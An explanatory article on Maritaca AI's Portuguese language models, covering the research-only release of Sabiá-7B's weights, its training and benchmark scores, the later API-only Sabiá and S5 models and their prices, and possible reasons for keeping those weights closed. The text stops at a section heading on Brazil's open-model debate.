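# Maritaca AI's release of the Sabiá-7B weights and its later API-only models

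## What was Sabiá-7B, and what did its licence allow?

Maritaca AI is a Brazilian company that trains large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for use in Portuguese. Its models are named Sabiá, after a songbird. In November 2023 the company released Sabiá-7B on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, under a licence that limits its use to research. Maritaca has since built stronger models, which it sells access to as an online service but does not release for download. Both decisions are relevant to a debate in Brazil about open models and how much the country should depend on foreign AI.

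Rodrigo Nogueira founded the company and is its chief executive. *Rodrigo Frassetto Nogueira*, a profile on the website of FAPESP, São Paulo state's research foundation, lists a degree in electrical engineering and a master's in computer engineering from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), a doctorate from New York University in 2019, and a post as volunteer professor at Unicamp. The founding date is less certain. Peq42's *Brazilian researchers develop their own chatGPT*, a blog post retelling an interview with the broadcaster SBT News, puts it a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so around October 2022. The post also names four of Nogueira's colleagues, Ramon Pires, Hugo Abonizio, Thales Almeida and Thiago Laitz.

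### Degrees of openness

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Sabiá-7B has nearly seven billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, examine it and train it further. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whatever the licence then allows. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training recipe, under permissive licences, so that other people can rebuild it from scratch. Nogueira makes much the same distinction in *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch*. He counts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral as open weights only, and reserves "open source" for releases like OLMo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data, scripts and training logs.

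An API-only model stays on servers that its provider controls. Users send requests and usually pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. They cannot inspect the model or keep a copy, and the provider can change or retire it. Maritaca's current models work this way. *Meet S5*, the company's page about its newest model, rules out both downloads and licences for customers' own machines.

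### How Maritaca made the model

Maritaca built Sabiá-7B by taking LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English text, and training it further on Portuguese text. This is called continued pretraining. The model is still trained to predict the next token, with its weights adjusted to make the right answer likelier next time, and only the training text changes. *Sabiá* (Pires, Abonizio and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes the method.

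The training text came from ClueWeb22, a collection of web pages that Carnegie Mellon University distributes to researchers. The team took the Portuguese part, filtered out low-quality pages, repaired garbled characters and dropped every document with fewer than 200 different tokens, which left 7.3 billion tokens. Training ran for 10,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 10.4 billion tokens in total, so the model went through the collection roughly one and a half times. It was still improving after the first full pass, but the team stopped because of the cost. This training added about one per cent to the amount of text that Meta had used.

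The team trained the much larger LLaMA-65B in the same way and named the result Sabiá-65B. It also created Sabiá-J by training an older model, GPT-J, on 7.8 billion tokens of Portuguese, to show that the method did not depend on a base model as good as LLaMA.

Anyone can check the price from the paper's figures. On a cluster of Google's AI chips, the 7B model processed 124,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 10.4 billion tokens take about 84,000 seconds, or a little over 23 hours. Google's list price for the cluster was 384 dollars an hour, which gives about 9,000 dollars. The 65B model processed 14,000 tokens a second, so it needed about 206 hours, close to nine days, and about 80,000 dollars. Maritaca's real bill was probably lower, since the paper acknowledges a grant of computing time from Google Cloud. But these sums cover only one successful run each, and leave out salaries, failed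 attempts and, above all, the far larger amount of computing that Meta had already put into the base models. Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, still list continued pretraining on Portuguese as the first stage of their work.

### What the Portuguese training achieved

To measure the effect, Pires and colleagues assembled Poeta, a set of 14 Portuguese test datasets. Brazilians wrote half of them in Portuguese, including slang-filled tweets and questions from the ENEM, the national university entrance exam. The other half are translations of English tests. The team showed the model some solved examples before each question, which is called few-shot testing.

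The tests differ in how far guessing will get you, so the authors did not simply average the raw scores. They used the Normalized Preferred Metric (NPM), which sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 100:

NPM = (1/N) × Σ [ 100 × (score − random score) / (highest possible score − random score) ]

The sum runs over all N datasets. Suppose a model gets 60% on an exam with five options per question. Guessing would yield 20%, so the model has covered 40 of the 80 points between guessing and a perfect score, and its normalised score is 50. The same 60% on a yes-or-no test, where guessing yields 50%, gives a normalised score of only 20.

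| Model | Written in Portuguese | Translated from English | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.2 | 45.8 | 33.0 |
| Sabiá-7B | 43.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.1 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
| Sabiá-65B | 69.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

These scores are now dated, but in 2023 they showed that a small Brazilian team had matched GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, in Portuguese, though GPT-4 remained well ahead. The first two columns are more informative than the last. Sabiá-7B gained 23 points over its base model on tests written by Brazilians and fewer than 8 on translated ones. The 65B model gained about 10 points and 1 point respectively. The Sabiá paper concludes that the extra training mainly taught the models facts about Brazil, including its history, books and geography, and improved their command of the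 language less.

The improvement may instead have come from test questions and answers in the web pages the models had read. The researchers can rule this out for the 2022 ENEM exam, which took place in November of that year, after the training text was collected. The improvement on that exam was larger than average, which is good evidence that leaked answers don't explain the gains, though it comes from only 118 questions. The researchers acknowledge that leaked answers remain possible for the other datasets.

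Part of the advantage was also short-lived. On Sabiá-7B's model card, its description page on Hugging Face, Maritaca AI lists a score of 43.7 for LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's next model of the same size. Meta had thus closed about two thirds of the gap between LLaMA-7B and Sabiá-7B without any special effort in Portuguese.

Across six English tests, the NPM fell slightly, from 50.1 for LLaMA-7B to 49.0 for Sabiá-7B. Pires and colleagues read this as a sign that specialising in one area weakens performance in others. That may well be true, but the evidence is thin, because they used no more than 350 questions from each test and Sabiá-7B did better than LLaMA-7B on two of the six.

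### What came out, and when

The paper appeared in April 2023. Maritaca AI (2023) released the weights seven months later, with the first recorded upload of files on 8 November. Nogueira uploaded the weights again on 24 February 2024, apparently to repackage them in a newer storage format. A snapshot of the repository taken during this change shows Maritaca AI deleting the files in the older format once the new ones were in place, and it contains no sign that the model was retrained.

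The Sabiá-7B download consisted of 13.5 gigabytes of weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and some configuration files. Maritaca AI's file list contains no training data or training code, so the model had open weights but was not fully open. The paper does describe the training method in some detail, including the learning rate and the software libraries.

Sabiá-7B was also a base model, which Maritaca had not trained to follow instructions. On the model card, Maritaca advises users to include examples in their prompts. The sample prompt contains two film reviews, labelled "positive" and "negative", followed by a third for the model to label. Turning Sabiá-7B into a chatbot like ChatGPT would have required a good deal of further training.

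The model card and the paper differ on some details. The training data ends in mid-2022 according to the card and in February 2022 according to the paper. Both dates fall before the November 2022 ENEM, so the argument about leaked answers still holds. The paper gives 1.52 passes through the data and the card about 1.4. The card is probably right, because 10.4 billion training tokens divided by the dataset's 7.3 billion is 1.42. The paper makes clear that Maritaca trained the model on 10.4 billion tokens in total, though the card's wording could be misread as 7 billion Portuguese tokens followed by 10 billion more.

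There is no sign that Maritaca published the weights of Sabiá-65B, the model that had matched GPT-3.5-turbo and scored 69.4 to Sabiá-7B's 48.5. The paper links only to Sabiá-7B. In *A New Generation of Portuguese Large Language Models* (2024), Maritaca wrote that it had "launched" Sabiá-65B almost a year earlier, but it did not mention a download, and "launched" could equally refer to a results paper or a service. Sabiá-J also seems to have stayed private.

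### The licence

The model card states in one line that Sabiá-7B is licensed on the same terms as LLaMA-1, for research only. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* grants a free, worldwide right to copy, distribute and modify the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It forbids any commercial or production use, military and nuclear uses, biometric processing, and surveillance, including research on surveillance. These bans also apply to derivative works, and therefore to Sabiá-7B, and to any data the software produces, including the model's answers. Permission ends automatically if the user breaks the terms, and Meta may also withdraw it at any time by giving notice.

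The licence allowed most of what a university was likely to want. A linguistics department could test the model's grammar, train it further on nineteenth-century novels, publish the findings and share the modified weights with other researchers on the same conditions. It could not use the model to run a help desk for students. Meta does not define "production", but a service that people rely on every day is hard to describe as research, even if it is free.

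Companies could use the weights too, since the agreement expressly allows an employee to accept it on an employer's behalf. A firm's research staff could compare Sabiá-7B with other models and publish the results. The firm could not build the model into a product or use it for internal business tasks such as sorting invoices. The clause on outputs also barred the firm from using the model to write training examples for a commercial system. It is unclear whether the firm could run a trial to find out if a product was worth building, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

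The ban on production use kept public agencies from deploying Sabiá-7B, even if their use was non-commercial. Brazil's Federal Audit Court, for example, runs an assistant named ChatTCU, which Nogueira cites as a case of the state's reliance on foreign models. Under Meta's terms, the court could have studied Sabiá-7B in a research project, but it could not have run ChatTCU on it. A police force could not have used the model even for research on surveillance.

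Some of the terms were less clear in practice. Meta requires anyone who redistributes the software or a derivative to include a copy of the licence, but Maritaca's repository has no licence file, so users who wanted to read the terms had to look elsewhere. It is also unclear whose permission they needed. The licence is personal and cannot be sublicensed, and Meta gave the original weights only to people who had filled in a form. In *llama 7B*, a third-party copy of the same base model, huggyllama asks people without Meta's approval not to use it. Yet under the agreement, anyone who uses the software also counts as having accepted it. On that reading, a researcher who downloaded and ran Sabiá-7B was bound by the terms and covered by them. People still passed the model on. TheBloke, for example, offers a compressed version, *Sabia 7B*, with the licence field set to "other".

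According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*, the university supplies the collection used to train Sabiá-7B for research purposes only, and both the organisation and each person who will have access must first sign an agreement. Those conditions help to explain the missing data, since Maritaca could hardly have posted its 7.3 billion tokens publicly when everyone with access to the source had to sign. A research group that signs can still rebuild Maritaca's collection, at least approximately, by ordering the text of ten billion pages on disk for 1,530 dollars plus shipping and applying Maritaca's published filters. The university's ordering instructions contain no rule about models trained on the data, so any such rule would have to be in the signed agreement. A research-only rule would have made little practical difference to people who downloaded Sabiá-7B, since Meta's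 licence already limited them to research.

Meta's licence also bound Maritaca. Sabiá-65B and Sabiá-7B were both derivatives of LLaMA, and on the plain wording of the licence, Maritaca could not have charged customers for using either model without Meta's separate agreement.

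## Which models did Maritaca offer only as a service?

Maritaca has sold access to each new generation of Sabiá since March 2024, and there is no sign that it has published the weights of any of them. People can use the models through the API or in a chat assistant, which the company called MariTalk in 2024. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, also lists a small MariTalk model that customers can run on Amazon's cloud.

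### Did the paid service come before Sabiá-7B?

The evidence doesn't show whether Maritaca was already selling access to a better model when it posted the Sabiá-7B weights in November 2023. It is therefore unclear whether the company has followed one policy throughout or changed course by introducing a paid API later. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) cites the MariTalk website as of 1 March 2024, so the assistant is older than the Sabiá-2 model, which came out on 13 March. Maritaca's launch announcement included sample code for its API but did not say when the paid service had begun.

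*Introducing Bode* (Garcia, Paiola and colleagues, January 2024), a paper from outside Maritaca, said that Sabiá was not openly available and that access might require an arrangement with the company. It overlooked the 7B weights, which Maritaca had released two months earlier. The remark about an arrangement could refer to a paid API or to private access for researchers, or it could be a guess, so the paper does little to show which models Maritaca offered only as a service.

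Maritaca held back its best model from the beginning, so the date is less important. *Advancing Generative AI for Portuguese with Open Decoder Gervásio PT*, a February 2024 paper on another Portuguese model, confirms that Maritaca had described Sabiá-65B but not distributed it. If Maritaca was charging for a service in 2023, it is also unclear which model customers were using, given the limits in Meta's licence.

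Maritaca had released the weights of the smaller of its two LLaMA-based models, but in 2024 it kept both sizes of Sabiá-2 closed.

### Sabiá-2

Sabiá-2 came in two sizes, Small and Medium. Almeida and colleagues say they trained the models on Portuguese text, with a knowledge cutoff of mid-2023. They withhold the architecture and training method for competitive reasons, and don't give the parameter count, base model or amount of data. Researchers linked to Maritaca could still build on the weights. In *Juru*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained Sabiá-2 Small further on Brazilian legal texts, which outsiders could not have done without the company's help.

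Almeida and colleagues compared Sabiá-2 with other models on 38 Brazilian exams held after mid-2023, so that the questions were unlikely to be in the training text. Sabiá-2 Medium averaged 65.6%, against 51.9% for Sabiá-65B and 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Maritaca charged a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's price per token.

Qwen 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 62.0%, so anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model almost as good as Maritaca's best. The gap was widest on the bar exam, where Sabiá-2 Medium scored 68.8% and Qwen 56.2%. Qwen was ahead on the entrance exam for graduate computing courses. Like Sabiá-7B, Sabiá-2 Medium did best on the questions most specific to Brazil. It was weakest in mathematics, answering 33.0% of the maths questions in the university entrance exams correctly, against 55.7% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

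Maritaca's announcement led instead with the result that Medium had matched or beaten GPT-4 on 23 of 64 exams. That count is less reliable than the averages because 26 of the exams are from 2022, before the training cutoff, and many of the 64 are short enough for scores to swing widely. Just putting the questions into MariTalk's chat format raised Medium's production engineering score from 34.5% to 55.2%, but changed its average over the 38 exams by less than half a point.

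### Sabiá-3 and Sabiá-3.1

Sabiá-3 followed in September 2024. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2024) are somewhat more open about how they made it in *Sabiá-3 Technical Report*. They took a "generalist" model with some command of language and reasoning, continued its pretraining on Brazilian text, and then trained it to follow instructions using examples written by people and by other models. They used Google's TPU v5 chips. They do not name the generalist model or give its size, and they say only that the training text was much larger than Sabiá-2's.

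Sabiá-3 averaged 79.0% on 93 exams, well above the 66.4% of Sabiá-2 Medium and close to the 80.8% of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. It also scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, which averaged 76.9%. Sabiá-3 cost $0.83 per million input tokens and $1.67 per million output tokens. For equal amounts of input and output, that was a fifth of GPT-4o's price and a little over a third of what the hosting company Together AI charged for Llama 3.1 405B. Sabiá-3 was therefore good value, even compared with open models, for customers who mainly needed knowledge of Brazil.

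Sabiá-3 was weaker at other kinds of work. It scored 78.0% on an English test of following precise instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, while Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller open-weight model, scored 80.5%. On tasks that required several rounds of calls to software tools, Sabiá-3 succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

Developers could try Sabiá-3 before paying. An older version of Maritaca AI's home page, *Artificial Intelligence for Brazil*, advertises free use in the chat assistant and four dollars of API credit. The company later added Sabiazinho-3, a cheaper model dated 6 February 2025, and revised the technical report to include it. The revised report marks Sabiá-2 Medium as "deprecated", a label for products that a company is retiring, but anyone who had downloaded Sabiá-7B could keep using it.

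The release date of Sabiá-3.1 is unclear, but the model existed by January 2026, when Maritaca compared its next generation of models with it.

### Sabiá-4 against an open-weight rival

Maritaca AI's *Blog da Maritaca* dates the preview of the cheaper Sabiazinho-4 to 5 January 2026 and that of Sabiá-4 to 19 January. In their February report, Laitz and colleagues describe four stages of training:

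1. They continued the pretraining of a general-purpose model on Portuguese text and Brazilian legal documents.
2. They trained it on long documents, so that it could handle 128,000 tokens at once, four times as many as Sabiá-3.
3. They fine-tuned it on examples of good answers in conversation, programming, legal work and the use of software tools.
4. They adjusted its answers to match human preferences in style and format.

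The report does not give the general-purpose model's name or size, or the amount of text the team used. It does compare Sabiá-4 with Qwen3 235B, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Test | Sabiá-4 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian federal law, multiple choice (%) | 97.4 | 65.9 |
| Legal drafting as a lawyer (out of 10) | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Legal drafting as a judge (out of 10) | 5.08 | 4.52 |
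| Brazilian exams, multiple choice (%) | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| Use of tools and web search (%) | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions over several turns (%) | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Conversation in Portuguese (% of wins against GPT-4o) | 53.8 | 65.6 |

Sabiá-4's lead of more than 31 points in federal law comes from a narrow test. The model must match a passage to the law it comes from, or the name of a law to the right passage. This rewards memory of legal texts, which the first stage of training supplied. Sabiá-4's lead is much smaller in drafting, which is closer to what lawyers and judges do. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on its low reasoning setting, scored lower than Sabiá-4 on the federal law test, at 74.9, but far higher in drafting, at 9.05 and 7.79.

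Qwen3 was clearly better in conversation. The team measured this by having a language model choose the better of each answer and GPT-4o's. Oddly, Sabiazinho-4 scored 66.0 on the same test, 12 points more than the larger and more expensive Sabiá-4. Laitz and colleagues do not explain this, so the conversation scores should be treated with some caution.

Qwen3 was also cheaper. According to Maritaca AI's launch announcement, *Sabiá-4*, running all the tests cost 80.49 reais on Sabiá-4, 44.36 reais on Qwen3 235B and 752.41 reais on GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Sabiá-4 was therefore much cheaper than the leading American models, but it no longer undercut the open-weight competition the way Sabiá-3 had undercut Llama 405B. Customers who chose it over Qwen3 paid more for better knowledge of Brazil, especially its laws.

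All these results come from Maritaca, which sells the models. Employees of Maritaca and Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal information company, wrote the report, and Maritaca's researchers designed most of the tests. As of February 2026, they had not yet published the questions on federal law and judges' drafting, so outsiders could not repeat those tests. Laitz and colleagues cite no independent evaluation of Sabiá-4. Almeida and colleagues wrote that independent researchers were examining the Sabiá-2 models for bias and false statements and would publish later, but that work did not concern exam scores.

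Maritaca's chief executive, Nogueira, acknowledges in *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI* that a team that keeps improving a model against the same tests will partly fit the model to those tests. He says Maritaca tries to limit this by constantly creating new tests. In his essay on training Brazilian models from scratch, he also warns that open-weight models tend to do much worse in outside tests than their developers report. The same caution should apply to Maritaca's own figures until someone else checks them.

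### What the models are built on

Nogueira's post on training gives the fullest account of the company's current method. Maritaca starts each generation from weights that another group has published, then continues the pretraining on tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. It does about 500 trial runs on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the individual weights) and about ten on models with 30 to 300 billion. It then trains the largest version, with around a trillion parameters, once or twice. The company uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each token, so a very large model takes much less computation to run.

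Nogueira illustrates the cost with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, trained on 500 billion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of calculations:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.47 × 10²³

One of Nvidia's B200 chips can do about 0.9 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so the run would take about 45,000 chip-hours and cost about 200,000 dollars at 4.40 dollars an hour. Nogueira puts a whole generation at around 1.4 million dollars, including trial runs and testing. These are estimates based on rental prices for computing, not Maritaca's accounts. They leave out salaries and what the other group spent on the original model, which for a leading model he puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

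He does not say which open model Maritaca used as the base for Sabiá-2, Sabiá-3 or Sabiá-4, or how large any of them is. This makes Maritaca's own contribution hard to measure. Anyone could compare Sabiá-7B with LLaMA-7B to see how much the Portuguese training had added, but they cannot do the same for Sabiá-4 because its base model is unknown. Maritaca may have started with Qwen3 235B, a weaker model or a stronger one, and the same scores would imply a different contribution in each case. Customers also cannot check what the original developers trained the base model on, or what licence they attached to it.

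### The newest models and their prices

Later in 2026 Maritaca added a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Maritaca AI's *Sabiá 4 Thinking* reports that running the company's tests on this model cost less than half as much as on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and about a third as much as on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

The newest model, S5, lets users adjust how much reasoning it does. Maritaca AI's current product page, *Intelligence that speaks your language*, lists web search and code execution among the model's tools and gives its limit as a million tokens at once. The prices below are per million tokens. Those for Sabiá-3.1 were converted from dollars at the rate Laitz and colleagues used, 5.4 reais to the dollar.

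| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-3.1 | about R$5.00 | about R$10.00 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | R$1.00 | R$4.00 |
| Sabiá-4 | R$5.00 | R$20.00 |
| Sabiá 4 Thinking | R$5.00 | R$40.00 |
| S5 | R$0.50 | R$2.50 |

Maritaca AI's *Pricing & Plans* lists discounts of up to 50% for work sent at night or in large batches, and a 30% surcharge for processing entirely within Brazil. The chat assistant has a limited free version and monthly plans at 59.90 and 120 reais.

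S5 costs a tenth as much as Sabiá-4 for input and an eighth as much for output, and is cheaper even than Sabiazinho-4, the budget model. At 5.4 reais to the dollar, it costs about 9 cents for input and 46 cents for output, roughly half the prices that Laitz and colleagues had listed for Qwen3 235B. Maritaca may have found a more efficient base model, cut its running costs or accepted a lower margin. Its product and price pages don't list S5's size, base model or training data, so customers cannot tell which of these explains the lower price.

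## Why were the stronger models kept closed, and what stayed open?

Maritaca has said it keeps its training methods private because of competition. It does not appear to have said publicly why it withholds the weights of its stronger models, so any explanation of that choice is partly guesswork.

### What the company has said

The earliest statement is a footnote in the Sabiá-2 report of March 2024. Almeida and colleagues wrote that "due to the current competitive landscape" they would not reveal the training methodology or the architecture. They did not mention weights. But nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. Publishing Sabiá-2's weights would therefore have revealed its architecture, though not its training method.

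In his essay on training Brazilian models from scratch, Nogueira argues that the government should fund competing teams and let them keep their training code and data-selection methods private. He writes that Maritaca has invested millions in its own methods and would not join a programme that forced it to release them. He adds that no team would put in its best effort if a competitor could rerun its published recipe the day after the project ended. Instead of requiring publication, he proposes that an outside auditor sign a confidentiality agreement and try to reproduce each team's results from its code and data.

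This argument supports keeping code and data private, but it doesn't settle whether weights should be private too. Nogueira says that private training methods give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek their competitive edge, yet he notes elsewhere in the essay that DeepSeek publishes its weights. He also isn't hostile to open releases, since his proposed selection criteria reward teams whose published models are downloaded often, and he cites his own open-source work on BERTimbau, an earlier Portuguese language model.

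Maritaca AI states the policy on weights on its website but gives no reason for it. It also says it does not currently let customers fine-tune its models on their own data. It suggests retrieval-augmented generation instead, in which software searches a customer's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

There is no sign that Maritaca has defended closed weights on safety grounds, as some AI companies do. Those companies argue that criminals could misuse a powerful model and that nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. Neither Nogueira's essay nor his post on how Maritaca trains its models makes this argument. His Hugging Face profile lists discussions that apparently include those about Sabiá-7B. Judging by their titles, users wanted help with fine-tuning, embeddings (numerical representations of text) and a model that repeated itself endlessly. No title mentions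 safety or the choice between open and closed models.

### Did Meta's licence force the change?

Maritaca may have kept the stronger models closed for legal reasons, though it has not said so. Meta's research-only terms for LLaMA also covered models derived from it, so Maritaca needed a different base model for anything it wanted to sell.

This may well explain why the company moved on from LLaMA, but it does not explain why it kept the new models closed. The terms that let Maritaca post Sabiá-7B would have let it post Sabiá-65B too. They did not cover Sabiá-J, which Pires and colleagues had built on GPT-J. GPT-J has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, that allows commercial use. Maritaca seems to have kept Sabiá-J private too.

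By the time Sabiá-2 came out, developers also had better base models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under terms that allow most commercial use, and Brazilian developers were soon publishing models built on it. The University of São Paulo, which keeps a list of Portuguese models, dates Bode to October 2023 and Canarim to November, both with public weights. The list also includes Amadeus-Verbo, a 2025 family from the Brazilian developer Amadeus AI. Its models are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, have up to 73 billion parameters and come with weights under Apache 2.0.

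A licence probably did not prevent Maritaca from sharing its later models. Nogueira says the company starts from weights that other groups have made public, and developers who publish weights usually let others share modified versions. Maritaca does not name its later base models, though, so an unusual licence remains possible. Secrecy about the base model is a more plausible obstacle. If Maritaca released the weights of Sabiá-4, outsiders could compare their structure and values with those of known open models and would probably identify the base model.

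### Would open weights have cost Maritaca sales?

The other explanation, also an inference, is commercial. Maritaca pays to develop each generation of models and recovers the money through API fees. If it published the weights under a permissive licence, a hosting company could sell the same model without having paid to develop it.

Nogueira estimates that the computing for one generation of models costs about 1.4 million dollars. He says a model with a trillion parameters fits on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips when it is only answering requests. At his rental price of 4.40 dollars per chip-hour, that machine costs about 35 dollars an hour, or 25,000 dollars a month. Both Maritaca and a rival would need more machines as they gained customers, but only Maritaca would have development costs to recover.

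Maritaca benefits from open weights in the same way. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Maritaca, describe continued pretraining as a cost-effective way to build on computing that somebody else has paid for. If Maritaca published its own weights, a competitor could build on its work just as cheaply.

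Maritaca gains little by hiding a specialised model if rivals can cheaply make their own. Nogueira would presumably reply that specialising a model isn't that cheap. His essay estimates that a competitive adaptation of an open model costs $1 million to $10 million for continued pretraining, $50,000 to $500,000 for training on example answers, and $500,000 to $10 million or more for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its answers. He also stresses the expertise involved. The commercial explanation works best if he is right, because a good model would then be expensive to develop and very cheap to copy.

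Other companies publish weights and sell access to the same models. DeepSeek is the best-known example. According to Nogueira's essay, it had 9.6% of the traffic in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. That figure doesn't show how much DeepSeek earned, since other companies can also host its models. Nogueira doubts that this practice can last. He expects the investment fund behind DeepSeek to want a return eventually, and says Mistral, Meta and Alibaba no longer publish their best models.

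New companies are still releasing open-weight models. The American startup Reflection AI launched its first in October 2026. It had 800 million dollars from Nvidia and partnerships with the US government and its allies, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Startup de IA apoiada por Nvidia e governo Trump lança modelo* (2026). A company with that much money can afford to give a model away before working out how to profit from it, while one that depends on API fees is less able to do so.

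Maritaca could also have published the weights and forbidden commercial use, as it did with Sabiá-7B. That would have kept honest competitors from selling the model, but violations would have been hard to detect because a company can run the weights behind its own API under a new name.

The explanation is weakest for old models. Maritaca marked Sabiá-2 Medium as deprecated in 2025 and could have released the weights then with little risk to sales, but there is no sign that it did. Perhaps the company still wanted to hide the architecture and the base model, or perhaps nobody thought a release was worth the effort. Competition is the most likely reason for the policy as a whole, since Maritaca cites it when withholding other things. Nogueira writes that some of the company's test sets stay private for "confidentiality, licensing or competitive reasons".

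### Tests and research papers

Maritaca publishes many of its tests. Maritaca AI's *Contributing to AI research* describes BLUEX, which uses entrance exams from two leading universities, and OAB-Bench, which uses the written part of the bar exam and grades the answers automatically. TiEBe has more than 17,000 questions about world events. Other tests cover Brazilian proverbs, literature and web research, and one measures whether a model has political opinions or agrees with the user.

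Maritaca's competitors can use these tests to find out what their models don't know about Brazil and then train them on the missing material. Publishing the tests also makes it easier for critics to check Maritaca's own claims. On its page about S5, its newest model, the company gives results on 12 public tests and links to code for repeating them. S5 came first on only one, which is based on the national entrance exam. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat it on nine of the 12, though S5 cost less to run on every test.

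The research papers also describe part of the training method. Nogueira's post on training lists work on choosing web pages, rewriting documents so that models learn more from them, and adding new knowledge when little text is available. Many of the authors are graduate students with ties to Maritaca. The company does not disclose how it combines these techniques in the models it sells, or what data it uses.

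### The Curió models

Some of the same researchers have also published weights. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on Portuguese text to test whether the text's quality matters more than its quantity. Thales Almeida and Nogueira list both Unicamp and Maritaca as affiliations, while Hélio Pedrini lists only Unicamp.

The team trained two models on ClassiCC-PT, a collection of 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They trained Curió 7B on 100 billion tokens without selecting by subject. For Curió-Edu 7B, they used software to pick out pages on education, science and technology, which left about 10 billion tokens, and trained the model on those twice. The scores below are on PoETa v2, a newer set of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, so they are not comparable with Sabiá-7B's 48.5 on the original Poeta.

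| Model | Tokens read in Portuguese training | Estimated training cost | NPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | none | none | 29.5 |
| Curió 7B | 100 billion | $7,000 | 34.6 |
| Curió-Edu 7B | 20 billion | $1,400 | 37.6 |

Training on the selected text produced a better model with a fifth of the computation. The paper reports two different final scores for Curió-Edu, including 36.3 in its text, but Curió-Edu is ahead on either figure. For models with 1.1 billion parameters, training on the selected text gave a slightly lower score than training on the full collection. Any competitor can use this finding about which text to train on, a choice Maritaca also faces in its own products.

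Sources disagree on whether Curió 7B was trained on 100 billion or 150 billion tokens. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on another family of Portuguese models, gives the figure as about 150 billion. That number may come from a smaller model, since ClassiCC-Corpus' *Curió 1.1B (intermediary checkpoint)* gives 150 billion for Curió 1.1B. The 100 billion figure is more likely to be right, because it comes from the people who trained the 7B model, and they say they could not afford to use the whole collection.

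The weights are on Hugging Face in the *Curio 7B* collection, under the research project's account, ClassiCC-Corpus, not Maritaca's. The licence is unclear. The model card for the 1.1B checkpoint has no licence field, and ClassiCC-Corpus' later variant, *Curio-rewrite-edu-7b*, has no card. Meta's Llama 2 terms still apply to Curió 7B because it is derived from Llama 2.

Curió fits the commercial explanation well because it is a small base model built on a model from 2023, and few customers would choose it over Sabiá-4. Juru, a legal model, may follow the same pattern. It was first built on Sabiá-2 Small, but the Juru-7B that USP lists with public weights is built on Mistral.

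### What researchers can do with API credits

Maritaca offers free API credits to students, professors and researchers who apply for them. Researchers can use the credits to study how a Sabiá model behaves, including whether it answers exam questions correctly, invents court rulings, or treats people differently according to their race or region. They can also repeat the company's own tests. By Maritaca's figures, running S5 on 1,000 questions from each of the 12 public tests would cost about 180 dollars, so a research group could pay for this without the credits.

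An API is much less useful than open weights for finding out why a model behaves as it does, because researchers cannot examine the model's internal calculations or change some of its weights to see what happens. They also cannot train it further, for example on medical records or an Indigenous language, because Maritaca does not offer fine-tuning. Maritaca can withdraw a model, so another team may be unable to repeat an experiment a few years later.

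Sabiá-7B has none of these limits. *PoETa v2* (2025) compares it with its base model, Meta's first LLaMA, and reports a gain of 12.5 points from the Portuguese training. The gain for Curió 7B was 5.3 points, though it was trained on ten times as much Portuguese. Sabiá-7B probably had more room to improve because Meta had filtered most other languages out of LLaMA's training text. Researchers can't make the same comparison for Sabiá-4, even with API credits, because its base model is secret.

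Open weights also let people test a model without asking its developer. The operators of the Open Portuguese LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, ran Sabiá-7B through nine tests and proposed adding the results to its model card. Maritaca AI's *Sabiá-7B* model card now lists them, including scores out of 100 of 55.1 on the national entrance exam, 41.4 on the bar exam, and 1.9 for judging how similar two sentences are. The last score may only mean that the model, which Maritaca never trained to follow instructions, gave its answers in the wrong format, and anyone can download the model to check.

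## How does the choice bear on Brazil's debate about open models?

Some Brazilians who call for open models want better science, which requires knowing how developers made a model. Others want AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run and control the AI it depends on, though they disagree about what that takes. A ministry that only wants to keep a model running needs the weights and some computers, while a researcher who wants to reproduce it also needs its training data and code.

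### The scientific complaint

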